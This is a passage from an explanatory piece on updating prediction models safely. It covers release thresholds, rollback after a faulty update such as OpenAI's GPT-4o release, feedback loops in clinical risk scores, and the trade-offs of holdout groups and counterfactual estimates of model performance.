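- On the unassisted test set, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy includes a loss of more than 4 points.
- For any type of report, most unaided reviewers reject the new suggestion and no engineer has confirmed it.
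- An experienced reviewer has described a specific fault that no existing test covers. Somebody then has to build the test first.

With 400 items and versions that differ on 10% of them, the interval extends about 3 points either way, so under the 4-point limit the new version passes only if it scores no more than about 1 point below the old one. By chance alone, the rule would block more than a quarter of updates that are just as good as the version they replace. With 1,600 items it would block almost none of them. The 4-point limit is a choice about how much harm the company will risk. Davis and colleagues note that a statistically significant change may be too small to matter in practice. With 8,000 items, even a harmless change would be statistically significant.

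The condition about experienced reviewers comes from the GPT-4o update described earlier, which OpenAI released despite its expert testers' doubts. That update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so the company has to test the combination as well as each change.

After release, the company can keep the old version running on a random tenth of reports. It should switch back to the old version if technicians find more misdiagnoses under the new one, or if *a* rises above a limit set in advance. Switching back can take time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o, and in the meantime it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm.

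Restoring the old model doesn't remove the new one's influence from the log. Reviewers made some of the logged decisions while looking at the new model's faulty suggestions, and the next retraining round would learn from those decisions. The company should use the provenance records to exclude them.

### Predictions that change the outcome

The unassisted test set works for incident reports because the tool's suggestion doesn't change whether a seal is cracked. In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome, which *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls *outcome performativity*. Hiding the prediction from whoever records the outcome doesn't help, because the doctor has already used it to treat the patient.

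*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong in either direction. A prediction can be self-fulfilling, as in the simulations by Adam and colleagues. For example, if a hospital offers a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 10%, patients with a predicted chance of 9% go without it and die. The retrained model then puts the chance for such patients at 0%.

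A successful model has the opposite problem. Suppose it raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent deterioration in 30 of those 60. Only 30 of the alerts now look correct, so the model's precision appears to be 30% instead of 60%. Retraining on these records would teach the model to underestimate the risk to such patients, and the next version might not raise alerts for them.

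Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published hospital model. The unchanged model appeared worse the more often staff intervened and the better the treatment worked, so a hospital could easily abandon a model that was saving lives.

There is little settled guidance on what to do instead. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that the literature rarely describes best practice for updating these models.

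#### Holdout groups

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues propose withholding a model's risk score from a random group of patients and retraining the model only on their data. Doctors can still offer these patients every treatment but decide without the score, so the outcomes show the risk under ordinary care.

A larger holdout group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without the current one. Suppose each held-out patient bears an extra cost *c*, and training on *n* patients leaves an inaccuracy that costs each of the other patients b/n. In a large population of *N*, the total is roughly

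cn + bN/n,

which is smallest at n = √(bN/c). Under these assumptions, a population four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large.

The researchers apply a fuller version of this calculation to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was about 10,300 by one method and 13,300 by another. The expected number of cases was almost the same for both, so the exact size matters little. The researchers used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with *n* because they had no access to the original patient data. Their figures imply between 15 and 35 additional cases of pre-eclampsia among the women held out.

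Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that giving everyone the score can be less ethical than holding some patients out, because the score then becomes increasingly inaccurate for everybody. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), who include some of the same researchers, are more cautious in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. In an ordinary clinical trial, doctors don't know which treatment is better, but a hospital that withholds a score already believes the score helps, and it asks some patients to go without it for the benefit of others.

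How the hospital chooses those patients creates further trade-offs. A simple random sample gives the best data, but asking for consent would probably make it unrepresentative. Volunteers have agreed to the risk, but they differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may serve everyone else worse. Holding out whole hospitals at random gives patients on the same ward the same care, but the standard of care then depends on where people live.

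Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency admission to hospital within a year, and family doctors consider it alongside much else they know about a patient. Withholding it would probably do little immediate harm, so they think a holdout group might be justifiable. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its prediction every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, where a missed alert could be fatal. They consider a holdout group there a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. However, an inaccurate score also does the most harm in settings where withholding it is most dangerous.

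#### Estimating what would have happened

Where a holdout group is unacceptable, researchers can try to calculate what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues first estimate how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk, then how many more patients received it because of the model. In the example above, the alerts led staff to treat another 10% of all patients, and treatment cut those patients' risk by 30 percentage points on average. The model therefore prevented 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 cases per 100 patients. Alerts covered 10% of patients, so the corrected precision is

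0.30 + 0.03 / 0.10 = 60%,

the true figure. If the hospital put the effect of treatment at 20 points instead of 30, it would get 50%.

In simulations, the method recovered the model's true performance. It handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. It also needs an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect. If doctors treat the sickest patients first and the records don't fully show how sick they were, the treatment will look less effective than it is, and no test on the same records can rule that out.

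Balcarcel and colleagues discuss models that include the treatment from the start and predict a patient's outcome under each option. These models depend on the same assumption unless the data come from a randomised trial. A trial that assigns whole hospital units to work with or without the model would measure its effect on patients directly, but it can take years, and the hospital may need to update the model again by the time it ends.
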